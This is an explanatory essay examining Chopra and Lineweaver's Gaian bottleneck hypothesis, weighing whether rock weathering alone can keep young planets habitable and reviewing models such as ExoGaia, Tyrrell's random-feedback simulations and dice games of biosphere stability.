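Chopra and Lineweaver mark four points, A to D, where organisms could alter the feedback loops. Life would stabilise the climate if it weakened the two positive loops or strengthened the two negative ones.

| Point | Loop without life | Type | What organisms might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Warming puts more greenhouse gas into the air, which causes more warming | Positive | Make or consume methane, carbon dioxide and hydrogen |
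| B | Warming speeds up weathering, which removes carbon dioxide | Negative, perhaps weak at first | Help to break down rock |
| C | Cooling spreads ice, which reflects sunlight and causes more cooling | Positive | Darken or brighten the surface |
| D | Warming produces more low cloud, which reflects sunlight | Negative, perhaps weak at first | Release particles on which cloud droplets form |

They cite earlier research on each point but do not calculate how strong any of these effects would have been on a young planet.

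Some microbes make methane, a strong greenhouse gas, and others consume it. *Co-evolution of primitive methane-cycling ecosystems and early Earth's atmosphere and climate* describes simulations of the early Earth, a thousand for each type of ecosystem, in which methane-makers appear first and methane-eaters later. Both kinds may have existed before photosynthesis, which would be early enough to fit Chopra and Lineweaver's argument. Some steps in the sequence very probably changed the atmosphere substantially.

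Microbes that can warm or cool a planet won't necessarily stabilise its climate. They would have to warm it when it was cold and cool it when it was hot, and it isn't obvious why they would. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to the 2025 restatement. Lineweaver and Chopra name ways for life to affect the climate, but don't explain why the net effect should be stabilising. Donoghue and colleagues' answer is that natural selection can favour lineages because they persist, but this idea is disputed.

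Life seems to have destabilised Earth's climate at least once, the opposite of Gaian regulation. The Huronian glaciation, more than two billion years ago, probably began when oxygen built up and destroyed the methane that had kept the planet warm, according to *Interaction between vegetation and Snowball phases in the late Proterozoic Earth* (2026). Photosynthetic microbes produced that oxygen, so their evolutionary success seems to have pushed the whole planet towards glaciation.

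### The timetable

Chopra and Lineweaver suggest that most wet, rocky planets have a similar early history. For about the first half billion years, the planet is too hot and too heavily bombarded for life. Between 0.5 and 1 billion years, it cools, impacts become rarer, and life begins, while water continues to escape. For a short time, planets orbiting anywhere from about 0.5 to 2 AU from their star may be habitable. Between 1 and 1.5 billion years, the climate usually runs away and life dies out. In rare cases, life has begun to regulate the climate by then and survives for several billion more years, until the star becomes too bright.

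On Earth, then, regulation would have begun by about 3 billion years ago. Even supporters of the Gaia hypothesis usually date it from about 2.5 billion years ago, but Chopra and Lineweaver propose that it could have started more than a billion years before that. They acknowledge a difficulty, which is that evolution tends to build larger units out of smaller ones, so an ecosystem spanning the planet ought to come last. They reply that stromatolites, which are among the oldest known fossils, are already the remains of ecosystems, in this case layered mats of bacteria. These fossils show that microbes formed communities early, but not that such communities could already influence a whole atmosphere.

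They also concede that the early impacts alone might kill nearly all young life. Survival would then not depend on regulation, and we should find that Earth has had unusually few large impacts.

### Venus, Earth and Mars

The main evidence that planets lose their water comes from deuterium, a form of hydrogen with atoms twice as heavy as ordinary ones. Ordinary hydrogen escapes into space more easily, so the share of deuterium rises as a planet dries out. Chopra and Lineweaver give the ratios of deuterium to ordinary hydrogen on Venus, Mars, Earth and the Sun as being in the proportion 2000:70:10:1.

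If Venus and Mars started with Earth's ratio of deuterium to ordinary hydrogen and lost only ordinary hydrogen, we can estimate their water loss from their present ratios. Mars has seven times Earth's ratio, so it would have kept a seventh of its water and lost 86%, close to the 85% that Chopra and Lineweaver cite. They think the remaining water froze into the polar caps and the ground. Venus has 200 times Earth's ratio, so it would have lost 99.5%. If some deuterium escaped too, the losses were larger.

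These shares do not reveal how much water Venus started with. It has so little vapour left that 200 times as much would amount to only about a thousandth of Earth's oceans. The original amount could have been far greater, because early escape may have been violent enough to carry off both kinds of hydrogen together. *Venus as an Analog for Hot Earths* (2018) describes a scenario in which the deuterium share began to rise only when little water was left. The ratio is therefore consistent with an early ocean but does not prove there was one, and researchers still dispute whether Venus had one.

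Chopra and Lineweaver infer from this history that Earth's escape may owe at least as much to its life as to its distance from the Sun. In the university's press release, *The aliens are silent because they're dead* (2016), Lineweaver says that any early microbes on Venus and Mars failed to stabilise a rapidly changing environment. But Venus receives nearly twice as much sunlight as Earth, while Mars receives less than half as much and has only about a tenth of Earth's mass. These differences would make Earth the expected survivor even if life had no effect on climate.

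Two failures are also far too few to establish a rate. Even if a third of such planets stayed habitable, there would be a 44% chance that neither of Earth's neighbours did.

### What the universe should look like

An emergence bottleneck and a Gaian bottleneck would leave different fossil evidence. If life seldom begins, most planets have no fossils, and the few with life keep it for billions of years. If life usually begins and then dies, traces of microbes should be widespread, and fossils of anything that takes several billion years to evolve should be extremely rare. In 1982, Richard Dawkins objected that the Gaia hypothesis would require a universe full of dead planets, with a handful of well-regulated ones among them. Chopra and Lineweaver accept this description of the universe and present it as a prediction.

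Astronomers may be able to test for a Gaian bottleneck by examining the atmospheres of planets around other stars. The gases of a lifeless planet tend to react with one another until they reach chemical equilibrium. In Earth's air, oxygen and methane destroy each other, but both remain because organisms keep replacing them. Chopra and Lineweaver expect nearly all old planets in habitable zones to have atmospheres in equilibrium, and most atmospheres out of equilibrium there to belong to planets younger than about 2 billion years. Equilibrium on old planets would also follow if life seldom began, so it cannot distinguish a bottleneck from a rare origin of life. Comparing planets by age might, because a bottleneck should make signs of life much more common on young planets than on old ones.

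The hypothesis also implies that liquid water on an old planet is a sign of life, because only inhabited planets would stay wet. Chopra and Lineweaver suggest that water may be a better sign than oxygen. But astronomers could use it this way only if they already accepted that lifeless planets dry out or freeze. Looking for old planets with oceans but no life is a more useful test, because finding even a few would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

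The nearest place to look is Mars, where rocks between 3.8 and 4.3 billion years old might preserve the unusual mix of carbon isotopes that organisms leave behind. Chopra and Lineweaver expect it will be hard to show that any such organisms arose independently of life on Earth. Bostrom feared such a discovery, but a Gaian bottleneck would be a filter that Earth has already passed. Chopra and Lineweaver therefore say that finding extinct Martian organisms of separate origin would not be bad news, though finding living ones might be.

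The reassurance depends on how surprising extinction on Mars would be if there were no bottleneck. Suppose a supporter of the bottleneck is practically certain that any Martian life would have died out, while a sceptic puts the chance at 90% because Mars is small and cold. Finding only fossils there would then favour the bottleneck by only about 10 to 9, though the same fossils would be very strong evidence against a rare origin of life. Most of the reassurance would therefore have to come from other reasons for believing in the bottleneck.

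### Why should regulation be rare?

Chopra and Lineweaver have to argue both that regulation evolved on Earth and that it hardly ever evolves elsewhere. They acknowledge that these claims are in tension, because every argument that makes regulation plausible on the early Earth also makes it plausible on other planets with similar chemistry.

They answer with an analogy to the English language. Linguists can trace how English developed and explain each stage, but nobody concludes that English will develop on other planets. The same may be true, they suggest, of human-like intelligence and early climate regulation.

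The reply shows that an event can be easy to explain afterwards without having been likely beforehand, but its analogy with English is a poor fit. English is one language among thousands, and people everywhere have developed some language. Likewise, a planet does not need Earth's particular microbes or methane cycle, because any combination of organisms that steadied the temperature would save it. Chopra and Lineweaver would have to show that temperature regulation by any organisms is rare, which is a much stronger claim than that Earth's version is unique.

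Chopra and Lineweaver borrow a model from Free and Barton, Probable Homeostatic Gaia, that makes the bottleneck harder to argue for. In this model, a planet with suitable starting conditions will probably produce a biosphere whose feedbacks extend its life. They can adopt it only if regulation is likely in the long run but almost never arrives in time. Earth would then be special because regulation evolved quickly there, and they do write of "unusually rapid" evolution.

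### How rare it would have to be

Chopra and Lineweaver never say how rare self-regulating biospheres are. The press release refers to "near universal early extinction", and the 2025 restatement concludes only that such biospheres "may be rare but they are plausible". The original paper comes closest to a figure when it compares biospheres with species, about 99.9% of which have died out. If biospheres died out at the same rate, 10 million out of 10 billion would survive. Chopra and Lineweaver also mention an estimate by Siegfried Franck and colleagues of about 500,000 "sister Gaias" in the Milky Way, a number that other physical obstacles could reduce. A recent review, *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability*, estimates the chance of an Earth-like biosphere at about one in 100 million, or roughly a thousand in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. That estimate is based on requirements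 such as the right atmosphere and the right mix of land and sea, so it doesn't measure how often life comes to regulate a climate.

To be sufficient on its own, a filter would have to stop all but about one of 10 billion biospheres. Climate regulation evolving too late is unlikely to stop that many by itself. Suppose regulation evolves at random, taking 5 billion years on average, and life has half a billion years before the climate runs away. About 9.5% of biospheres, or some 950 million, would survive. For only one to survive, the average wait would have to be 5 billion billion years.

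Several slow steps would be less extreme. If regulation required six innovations in sequence, each taking 5 billion years on average, about 13 biospheres in the galaxy would complete them within half a billion years. With seven innovations, the expected number falls below one. But this would be a series of hard steps like Hanson's, confined to the planet's early history.

In both versions runaway climates kill life, but the number of survivors depends on biology. If the rare thing is an innovation, the filter is more an improbable evolutionary step that must happen before a deadline than a lethal process. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* calls nonbiological requirements, such as a planet's mass or orbit, "try-once" steps if they succeed or fail immediately with no second chance. Failure of Gaian regulation would also be final, although the term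 doesn't cover biological conditions.

The filter would be more purely physical if Earth stayed habitable by luck. Climates would run away on nearly every planet, whatever its microbes did, and observers would find themselves on one of the few exceptions. Toby Tyrrell, a critic of the Gaia hypothesis, prefers the luck explanation, and Chopra and Lineweaver list it among the ways they could be wrong.

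Chopra and Lineweaver claim only that the bottleneck can help to resolve Fermi's paradox. A lower death rate might be enough for that, since survivors still have billions of years of evolution ahead of them. Premise 4 would also have to hold almost everywhere for the bottleneck to empty the galaxy by itself. If one planet in a thousand had a climate that stayed mild without help from life, 10 million of 10 billion biospheres would survive, however rare regulation was. Chopra and Lineweaver note that if continents rose above the sea earlier than they assume, the weathering of rock could have kept the young Earth temperate by itself, and it could have done the same on other planets where land formed early.

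## Whether a lifeless planet can keep a habitable climate

The fourth premise of the Gaian bottleneck is that physics and chemistry alone cannot steady a young planet's climate. Whether that is true depends mostly on the weathering of rock. If weathering can steady the climate without life's help, life does not need to regulate the climate to survive, so it does not matter how rarely such regulation evolves.

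### The carbonate-silicate cycle

Volcanoes constantly add carbon dioxide to the air. At the rate assumed by Walker, Hays and Kasting (1981), in *A Negative Feedback Mechanism for the Long-Term Stabilization of Earth's Surface Temperature*, they would double the carbon in the ocean and atmosphere in only 400,000 years, so something must remove it about as fast. Geologists call the process the carbonate-silicate cycle:

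1. Carbon dioxide dissolves in rain and forms a weak acid.
2. The acid slowly dissolves silicate rocks, freeing calcium and magnesium.
3. Rivers carry these to the sea, where they combine with dissolved carbon to form carbonate minerals such as limestone.
4. Moving plates of crust drag some of the carbonate down into the hot interior. Heat drives the carbon dioxide out again, and volcanoes return it to the air.

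None of these steps needs life. Shell-building organisms make most of the carbonate in today's oceans, but in a lifeless sea, dissolved minerals would build up until carbonate formed on its own (Abbot, Cowan and Ciesla, 2012, *Indication of insensitivity of planetary weathering behavior and habitable zone*).

The cycle works as a thermostat because the second step speeds up with warmth. If a planet warms, its rocks dissolve faster and more rain falls on them. Carbon dioxide then leaves the air faster than volcanoes replace it, and the planet cools until removal matches supply again. Cooling has the opposite effect. Walker and colleagues wrote the global weathering rate W as

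W/W₀ = (P/P₀)^0.3 × e^(ΔT/13.7),

where P is the pressure of carbon dioxide, ΔT is the difference from today's average temperature in degrees Celsius, and the subscript 0 marks present values. With carbon dioxide held fixed, 10 °C of warming roughly doubles the rate.

The numbers are rough because the exponent for carbon dioxide comes from laboratory experiments at 100–200 °C and at pressures thousands of times higher than in today's air. Walker and colleagues could not check that it holds under ordinary conditions. In their calculation, weathering only halves the temperature change that a brighter or dimmer Sun would cause. With the Sun 25% fainter, they still find a frozen Earth about 18 °C colder than today.

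A frozen planet can thaw, though. Ice stops the rain and almost stops the weathering that removes carbon dioxide, while volcanoes keep emitting it. At Earth's present rate they would add one bar of carbon dioxide, about as much gas as today's entire atmosphere, in 20 million years, and Walker and colleagues expect that to melt the ice. This is a serious problem for the part of the Gaian bottleneck hypothesis in which lifeless planets freeze.

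The same process explains why modern calculations give a wide habitable zone. Hart's zone was so thin because his model left this feedback out. On a planet farther from its star, rock weathers more slowly, so carbon dioxide builds up until the planet is warm enough for weathering to remove the gas as fast as it is supplied. *A Statistical Comparative Planetology Approach to Maximize the Scientific Return* (2019) attributes to this feedback the move of the outer edge from Hart's 1.01 AU to 1.67 AU in a 1993 calculation. Beyond the edge, extra carbon dioxide no longer warms the planet, because the gas condenses or scatters away too much sunlight.

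A habitable climate is less secure in the outer part of this zone. *Climate Stability of Habitable Earth-like Planets* (2014) explains that on a planet without land plants, carbon dioxide speeds up weathering, which limits how much of the gas can build up on the distant planets that most need its warming. These planets are also less able to recover from a global freeze. According to *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets*, a freeze probably becomes permanent if carbon dioxide condenses at the poles, which is likely to matter only on planets with less than about 62% of Earth's present sunlight. Four billion years ago, when the Sun was about a quarter fainter, that limit lay near 1.1 AU. A planet that froze at 1.2 AU might have stayed frozen for more than 2 billion years before the brightening Sun thawed it. Chopra and Lineweaver's pessimism is much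 more plausible for such planets than for one in Earth's orbit.

### How much land the thermostat needs

Chopra and Lineweaver think the young Earth had too little land for this thermostat to work, because they take its strength to be roughly proportional to the area of exposed land. They estimate that land covered 2–3% of the surface, compared with nearly 30% today, but they assume that the hot early crust was too weak to support high ground. In models without this assumption, land could have covered up to about 12%.

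The proportionality is the weaker part of the argument because it confuses the amount of weathering with its response to temperature. On a planet with little land, carbon dioxide builds up until weathering removes it as fast as volcanoes supply it. The planet settles at a higher temperature, but weathering still speeds up when the planet warms and slows down when it cools. Walker and colleagues already noted that less land has the same effect in their equations as more volcanic gas. With a tenth of today's land and a Sun 25% fainter, those equations give an Earth about 5 °C warmer than today instead of 18 °C colder. Scarce land would therefore have helped keep the young Earth from freezing.

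Abbot and colleagues studied this question with a simple model of climate and weathering. Reducing land from 99% of the surface to 1%, about the combined area of Greenland and Mexico, warmed the planet moderately and had very little effect on how well it resisted changes in sunlight. Chopra and Lineweaver cite this paper when they argue that early land was scarce, but its main result is that scarcity hardly affects climate stability as long as there is some land.

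The result holds only while rain has fresh minerals to dissolve. Once those at the surface are gone, further warming cannot speed up weathering, and the thermostat fails. This probably happens when land covers less than about 1–1.5% of the surface, which is close to the 2–3% estimate. The type of rock also matters. *Climates of Terrestrial Exoplanets and Biosignatures* (2026) describes conditions in which water becomes saturated with dissolved minerals and weathering slows as the planet warms, which would make the feedback positive.

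Evidence of early land has been accumulating. Eos reports that Australian zircons, which are tiny, durable crystals, preserve signs of rain falling on land about 4 billion years ago. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison account of newer work on zircons, geologist John Valley says there was dry land "very early on" and a habitable surface some 800 million years before the oldest accepted microfossils. Greber, Murphy and colleagues infer from silicon isotopes that exposed land was weathering 3.7 billion years ago (*Silicon isotopic signatures of granitoids support increased weathering of subaerial land*).

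Larger areas of land emerged later. *Magmatic thickening of crust in non-plate tectonic settings initiated the subaerial rise* (Chowdhury et al., 2021) dates the emergence of the first continents to around 3.2 billion years ago, and *Rise of major subaerial landmasses about 3.0 to 2.7 billion years ago* dates major landmasses to the period in its title. The older traces of land make an Earth with no land at all unlikely, but a few islands could have left them, so they do not show that land covered even 1% of the planet.

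### Weathering under the sea

Rock also weathers on the sea floor, where seawater circulates through volcanic rock and dissolves it. This releases calcium, which traps carbon as carbonate in the rock's pores. The process can regulate the climate only if the reactions respond to surface temperature. Abbot and colleagues assumed they do not, because heat from Earth's interior sets the temperature inside the rock. Under that assumption, weathering cannot regulate the climate of a planet covered entirely by ocean.

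Krissansen-Totton, Arney and Catling (2018), in *Constraining the climate and ocean pH of the early Earth*, assume the opposite, based on laboratory experiments and geological data for the last 100 million years. A warmer climate warms the deep ocean, which warms the water in the pores and speeds up the reactions. They simulated the last 4 billion years of Earth's carbon cycle 10,000 times, drawing uncertain quantities, such as land area and volcanic activity, from wide ranges. In these simulations, the average surface temperature almost always stayed between 0 and 50 °C from 4 to 2.5 billion years ago.

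They then removed all the early land. The planet warmed by another 10–15 °C, sea-floor weathering sped up to compensate, and the temperature settled at a median of about 32 °C. Methane, the gas through which early microbes might have regulated the climate, was not needed in either case. When they added a lot of it, carbon dioxide fell, which offset part of the methane's warming.

This is the most direct evidence against the fourth premise, because it covers the period from about half a billion to 1.5 billion years after Earth formed, when Chopra and Lineweaver expect most biospheres to die. It depends heavily on how the sea floor responds. When Krissansen-Totton and colleagues held sea-floor weathering constant, possible temperatures 4 billion years ago ranged as high as 97 °C. If both land and sea floor ran out of fresh rock, carbon dioxide would reach excessive levels within a few hundred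 million years.

Researchers still disagree about how strong the effect is. *Lithologic Controls on Silicate Weathering Regimes of Temperate Planets* (2020) treats seafloor weathering as potentially equivalent to weathering on land, while *Water versus land on temperate rocky planets* (2025) cites work that finds it less effective.

Even if the sea floor does not respond, a planet without land may be able to stay habitable. Abbot and colleagues suggest that as it lost water in a moist greenhouse, the falling sea would eventually expose land. The fresh rock would weather rapidly and draw down carbon dioxide, which would stop the water loss and leave a planet with both land and ocean. They call this a "waterworld self-arrest". It would limit the heating side of the bottleneck through physical processes alone, although the calculation is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

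### Simulated planets without life

*The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets* tests the thermostat on simulated, lifeless copies of Earth. In the model, disks representing continents drift over a sphere and collide, raising mountains that supply fresh rock. A planet no longer counts as habitable if its average temperature rises to 40 °C or falls to 0 °C.

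| What the model includes | Planets that stay habitable |
|---|---|
| Fresh rock from continental collisions only | 16% |
| Fresh rock also from wind-blown dust and erosion | 95% |
| The same, with a brightening Sun | 32% |
| The same, with sea-floor weathering that responds to temperature | 97% |

The results in the table vary widely with details that nobody has measured on another planet. But the criteria for counting a planet as a failure are strict. Many microbes thrive above 40 °C. Global freezes account for 48 percentage points of the 68% failure rate in the third row, yet Earth seems to have recovered from such freezes. The runs with a brightening Sun also begin 3 billion years ago, after the period in which the bottleneck should cause most extinctions.

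In *Not Earth-like Yet Temperate?*, Langbert and Apai (2026) allow for planets less like Earth. They give each planet a weathering thermostat plus an unknown extra feedback, and vary its sunlight and volcanic activity widely. In more than 20,000 runs without life or sea-floor weathering, planets with no extra feedback spent on average 40–45% of the time at temperatures that known bacteria can tolerate. With the strongest destabilising feedback they tried, far stronger than any known on Earth, the average fell to about 13–16%. Langbert and Apai assume that weathering works, so their results cannot confirm that it does, but they do show that it is hard to overwhelm a working thermostat on every planet.

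Observations of Earth can only partly show whether a lifeless planet can keep a habitable climate. Ocean News' *Earth Can Regulate Its Own Temperature Over Millennia, New Study Finds* reports that past temperatures give evidence of a stabilising feedback, which acts about as quickly as weathering should. But those temperatures come from an inhabited planet, where roots and decaying matter raise the carbon dioxide in soil to more than ten times its level in the air, which may speed up weathering. Earth's stability could also be partly due to luck.

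### What Venus and Mars lost

Venus is evidence for the bottleneck only if it was once habitable. In 2021, Martin Turbet and colleagues simulated the planet soon after it formed, when all its water was still steam. In their model, clouds gathered mainly on the night side, where they trapped heat without reflecting any sunlight, so the steam never condensed into an ocean.

Tereza Constantinou and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2024 from Venus's present atmosphere. Chemical reactions there steadily destroy water vapour and other gases, so volcanoes must replace them to keep the atmosphere as it is. The volcanic gas that would do this is at most 6% water, whereas volcanic gas on Earth is mostly steam. Such a dry interior suggests that Venus lost its water while its surface was still molten.

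Michael Way and Anthony Del Genio had argued in 2020 that Venus could have stayed temperate for billions of years. Their simulations started with liquid water on the surface, which allows a slowly rotating planet to develop thick clouds that shade its day side. The two sets of simulations therefore differ less in how a Venusian ocean would behave than in whether steam could have condensed to form one. Constantinou and colleagues' result supports the view that Venus was dry from the start. If that is right, Venus never lost a habitable climate, and Mars is Chopra and Lineweaver's only example in the solar system of a planet that did.

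Mars had rivers and lakes more than 3.5 billion years ago, but it lost them. But a climate thermostat needs volcanoes to return carbon dioxide to the air, and Mars, with a tenth of Earth's mass, cools faster inside than Earth and holds its atmosphere less firmly. In 2025, scientists working with the Curiosity rover reported iron carbonate in Martian rocks and inferred that the rocks had taken up more carbon dioxide than had returned to the air.

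Mars was also too far from the Sun. When the Sun was a quarter fainter, Mars received about 32% of the sunlight that Earth receives today, less than the 36% or so at the outer edge of the habitable zone. Venus was too close to the Sun even then, so neither planet shows what happens to an Earth-sized planet within the zone.

### Tests on other planets

Planets around other stars could test whether weathering regulates climate. If it does, planets farther out in the habitable zone should hold more carbon dioxide, because they need more to stay warm. Without such regulation, there is no reason to expect this pattern. In 2019, *A Statistical Comparative Planetology Approach to Maximize the Scientific Return* described this weathering feedback as untested on exoplanets.

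Observations published in 2025 did not settle whether a lifeless planet can keep a habitable climate. Most of the rocky planets that astronomers can check for an atmosphere orbit small red stars, whose early ultraviolet light may have stripped the air away entirely. The James Webb Space Telescope's first results for TRAPPIST-1 e, an Earth-sized planet in the habitable zone of such a star, made a thick hydrogen atmosphere unlikely. They could not establish whether the planet has any atmosphere, because starspots produce signals that are hard to separate from those of a planet's air. Finding bare rock there would show that red stars destroy atmospheres, but it would provide little evidence about weathering on a planet that kept its air and water.

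A proper test needs many Earth-like planets around Sun-like stars, and observing them will require instruments such as NASA's proposed Habitable Worlds Observatory. Even then, a trend in carbon dioxide would show only that something regulates these climates. Astronomers could attribute the regulation to lifeless chemistry only if they found the same trend among planets with no sign of life. Finding the trend only on planets whose air contained both oxygen and methane would be good evidence for Chopra and Lineweaver's hypothesis.

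### Refuges below the surface

Some life can survive on a planet whose surface climate is no longer habitable. On Earth, microbes live several kilometres down in the rock, some of them on chemical energy that does not depend on sunlight. Chopra and Lineweaver suggest that early impacts may have favoured organisms that could live deep underground.

Deep rock offers life little protection from a full runaway greenhouse. The most heat-tolerant known microbes stop growing at about 122 °C, and Earth's internal heat typically brings the crust to that temperature within 4 or 5 km of the surface, so life could not escape a hot surface by moving ever deeper. If the surface rose to 1,100 °C, heat would spread down through the first kilometre in roughly 30,000 years and through 5 km in less than a million.

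Cold is much easier to survive. A planet's internal heat can keep water liquid under kilometres of ice, as it does on Jupiter's moon Europa with help from the tides. On a planet like Mars, liquid water could persist deep in the rock for billions of years after the surface froze. Microbes living in Martian rock today would mean that life on Mars had not died out, even if the surface climate failed as Chopra and Lineweaver describe.

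Whether a freeze could act as a Great Filter depends mainly on whether the surface thaws. If it does, the surviving microbes can spread again. If it stays frozen, they may live on indefinitely in refuges, but they are unlikely to produce a civilisation that anyone could see. Refuges therefore weaken the claim that most life goes extinct more than they weaken the bottleneck as an explanation for why we see no other civilisations.

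### How few thermostats the bottleneck allows

Life could survive the Gaian bottleneck in a galaxy of 10 billion living planets even if far fewer than one in a thousand could keep a habitable climate without life's help. Suppose only one planet in a hundred has a suitable amount of water, one in a hundred of those has volcanoes that stay active long enough, and one in a hundred of the remainder has the right kind of rock. That leaves 10,000 planets whose climates stay habitable whatever their microbes do.

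Even Hart's narrow zone, from 0.95 to 1.01 AU, would leave too many habitable planets for climate failure alone to be the Great Filter. If planets are spread evenly between 0.5 and 2 AU, the range in which Chopra and Lineweaver think young planets may briefly be habitable, about 4% of them fall in Hart's zone, or some 400 million in the galaxy. Chopra and Lineweaver suspect that no orbit is safe without life, but they offer no calculation in which the zone disappears.

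Uncertainty about the thermostat does make the bottleneck somewhat more plausible. If weathering of the sea floor does not respond to temperature, that is probably true everywhere, and every planet without land would lack a thermostat. But the bottleneck also requires weathering on land to fail as a thermostat on practically every planet that has land. Planets surely differ in their land, water and volcanic activity, and it is hard to see why no combination of these would keep the climate habitable.

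A more modest bottleneck is still plausible, particularly for small planets, very dry ones and those in the outer habitable zone. If it destroyed nine in ten biospheres, it would provide one of the ten tenfold reductions needed to empty the galaxy.

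## How often life comes to regulate its planet

If weathering cannot keep a planet's climate habitable, the planet's microbes have to do so or die out. Earth is the only known inhabited planet, so researchers can study how often microbes succeed only by using models. The answer is relevant to an old disagreement about why Earth has stayed habitable for about 4 billion years.

Probable Gaia is the view that life usually comes to stabilise its planet, because interactions between life and its surroundings normally produce stabilising feedbacks. Lucky Gaia is the view that Earth's stabilising feedbacks arose by chance and that most planets with life never get them. On this second view, Earth's long habitability needs no further explanation, because observers can exist only on a planet that stayed habitable.

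Selection by survival is compatible with both views. If many planets have life, those with unstable climates lose it first. The surviving biospheres are then more stable on average than the original ones, even if no biosphere has become more stable. This happens whatever share survives, so we can't infer how many biospheres survive from how stable they are.

A Gaian bottleneck could leave the galaxy empty only if life almost never came to regulate its planet in time. This fits Lucky Gaia much better than Probable Gaia.

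### Microbes that eat their atmosphere

In *Gaian bottlenecks and planetary habitability maintained by evolving model biospheres* (2018), Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues built a model called ExoGaia to test whether bottlenecks appear when microbes and an atmosphere change each other. The air on each simulated planet can contain eight invented gases. Some trap heat and the others reflect sunlight. A few of the gases flow in steadily, as if from volcanoes, and a small fraction of the atmosphere leaks away at each step. The planets differ only in the chemical reactions that turn some gases into others, which the researchers chose at random.

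The model adds a single species when a warming planet first reaches the temperature that microbes prefer. Each species eats one gas and excretes another, and mutations produce new species that use different gases. Most of the planets would become far too hot without life.

Microbes can prevent this without any species evolving to do so. On a planet slightly cooler than they prefer, warming makes them multiply and eat more of the gases in the air, which on average trap heat. The planet then cools, the microbes grow more slowly, and the gases build up again. But on a planet warmer than they prefer, further warming kills microbes, the survivors together eat less gas, and the planet keeps heating up until none are left.

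Nicholson and colleagues tested nine values, from 10% to 90%, for the chance that a reaction links any two gases. For each value they simulated 100 planets and ran each planet 100 times. The table covers five of the nine values.

| Chance that two gases are linked | Planets where life never took hold | Planets where life lasted in every run | Other planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 1 | 81 |
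| 30% | 38 | 7 | 55 |
| 50% | 39 | 31 | 30 |
| 70% | 15 | 64 | 21 |
| 90% | 12 | 77 | 11 |

At the 90% setting, life therefore lasted to the end in between 77% and 88% of runs. Across all nine settings, life survived every run on 305 of the 900 planets, about a third.

More reactions help because they form closed loops, which turn the microbes' waste back into food. Microbes that control one gas in a loop indirectly control the others. A bottleneck appears on planets that have many loops but also two gases that no reaction removes. On one of these planets, the first microbes could eat only one of the two gases. In one run, their descendants evolved to eat the second gas too, and life lasted to the end of the run. In another run on the same planet, they did not, so the second gas accumulated and the planet overheated. This closely resembles Chopra and Lineweaver's proposal that life has to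 evolve an innovation before a deadline.

On planets with few loops, life often takes hold but dies out at an unpredictable later time, because microbes have to close the loops themselves and any disturbance to them spreads. Life survives every time on the planets with the most loops. Donoghue and colleagues therefore point out that the bottleneck is only one of several histories that ExoGaia makes plausible.

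In ExoGaia, 44 planets would have settled at a habitable temperature without life, but life lasted in every run on only one of them. On most of the rest it never took hold or later died out, largely because the microbes ate the gases that kept the planet warm. This result does not test whether a lifeless thermostat would save many biospheres, because these planets had no thermostat. ExoGaia's reactions do not respond to temperature, so the planets were temperate by coincidence. After the microbes had cooled them, the inflow of new gases could warm them again, but on some planets this happened too slowly to save the microbes. Weathering would have helped, because it removes less carbon dioxide from the air when a planet is cold.

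### A hundred thousand random planets

ExoGaia also leaves out asteroids, eruptions and changes in the star. Tyrrell (2020), in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, included such disturbances but did not simulate organisms. The model tracks only a planet's surface temperature T, which changes at the rate

dT/dt = f(T) + φt.

Here f(T) is the combined effect of all the planet's feedbacks, biological or not, at temperature T. The second term is a slow drift, such as the effect of a brightening star, that grows with time t at rate φ.

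Tyrrell gave each planet random feedbacks. The model places between 2 and 20 points evenly across the habitable range, from −10 to 60 °C, draws a random rate of warming or cooling at each point, and joins these rates with straight lines. A planet is stable at any temperature where its feedbacks warm it when it is slightly colder and cool it when it is slightly hotter. Over 3 billion years, an average planet undergoes about 12,000 sudden changes of around 2 °C, 220 of around 8 °C, and two or three of around 32 °C.

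Tyrrell simulated 100,000 planets, running each 100 times with a new starting temperature and new shocks each time. Only 1.45% of the 10 million runs stayed habitable for the full 3 billion years. If every planet had had the same chance of success, about 77,000 would have succeeded at least once. If luck had played no part, 1,450 planets would have succeeded every time and the rest would never have succeeded. In the simulation, 8,710 planets succeeded at least once, and only one succeeded every time.

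A planet that stayed habitable in its first run had a 39% chance of doing so in a second. That is about 27 times the average success rate, so these planets tended to have good feedbacks, but they were still more likely to fail. Tyrrell concludes that Earth's long habitability was probably not inevitable and expects most planets that look like twins of Earth to be uninhabitable.

A planet with no feedbacks, relying on luck alone, is much less likely to stay habitable. Tyrrell simulated one whose temperature drifted from shock to shock, and it became uninhabitable in all 1,000 runs. That result is still consistent with a success rate of 0.3%, but we can estimate the rate more closely by treating the temperature as a random walk. With the fewest shocks the model allows, such a planet has very roughly one chance in 10 billion of staying habitable for 3 billion years. With an average number of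 shocks, the chance is below one in 10³⁰. If every planet in a galaxy were like this, almost certainly none would stay habitable that long.

Random feedbacks are far better than none because some planets get a thermostat by chance. A planet with only two points has one if it warms at the cold end and cools at the hot end, which happens a quarter of the time. One planet in 19 has two points, so one in 76 gets this simplest thermostat. It does not guarantee survival, since the stable temperature may lie close to a limit or drift past it, but it helps to explain why the success rate is around 1% rather than around one in a billion.

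### Dice with a memory

How many biospheres survive depends partly on whether they tend to become more stable with age. *Does Gaia Play Dice?* (Arthur and Nicholson, 2024) studies this question with games simple enough to work out by hand. A die stands for an inhabited planet, and each roll begins a period of stability that lasts as many time steps as the number rolled, so a high number means a stable biosphere.

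In the simplest game, selection by survival, a player rolls many six-sided dice once and removes each die after the number of steps it shows. The average number showing is 3.5 at first. After three steps, the ones, twos and threes are gone, and the average of the remaining dice is 5, although no die has changed its number.

Sequential selection is like rolling one die again whenever its time runs out, just as life may recover from a mass extinction and settle into a new state. The average roll is still 3.5, but a six stays on the table six times as long as a one, so the average at a random moment is 4.33. For the same reason, we would expect to find Earth in a stable period even if earlier crises had not made its biosphere more stable.

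In one version of sequential selection with memory, every six adds another die, and from then on only the highest die counts. The average number seen at a random moment rises from 4.33 with one die to 4.91 with two and 5.22 with three. The extra dice represent what life keeps after a crisis, such as dormant microbes and genes that have spread between species. A recovering biosphere has more to build on after each crisis, so the states it finds tend to be more stable.

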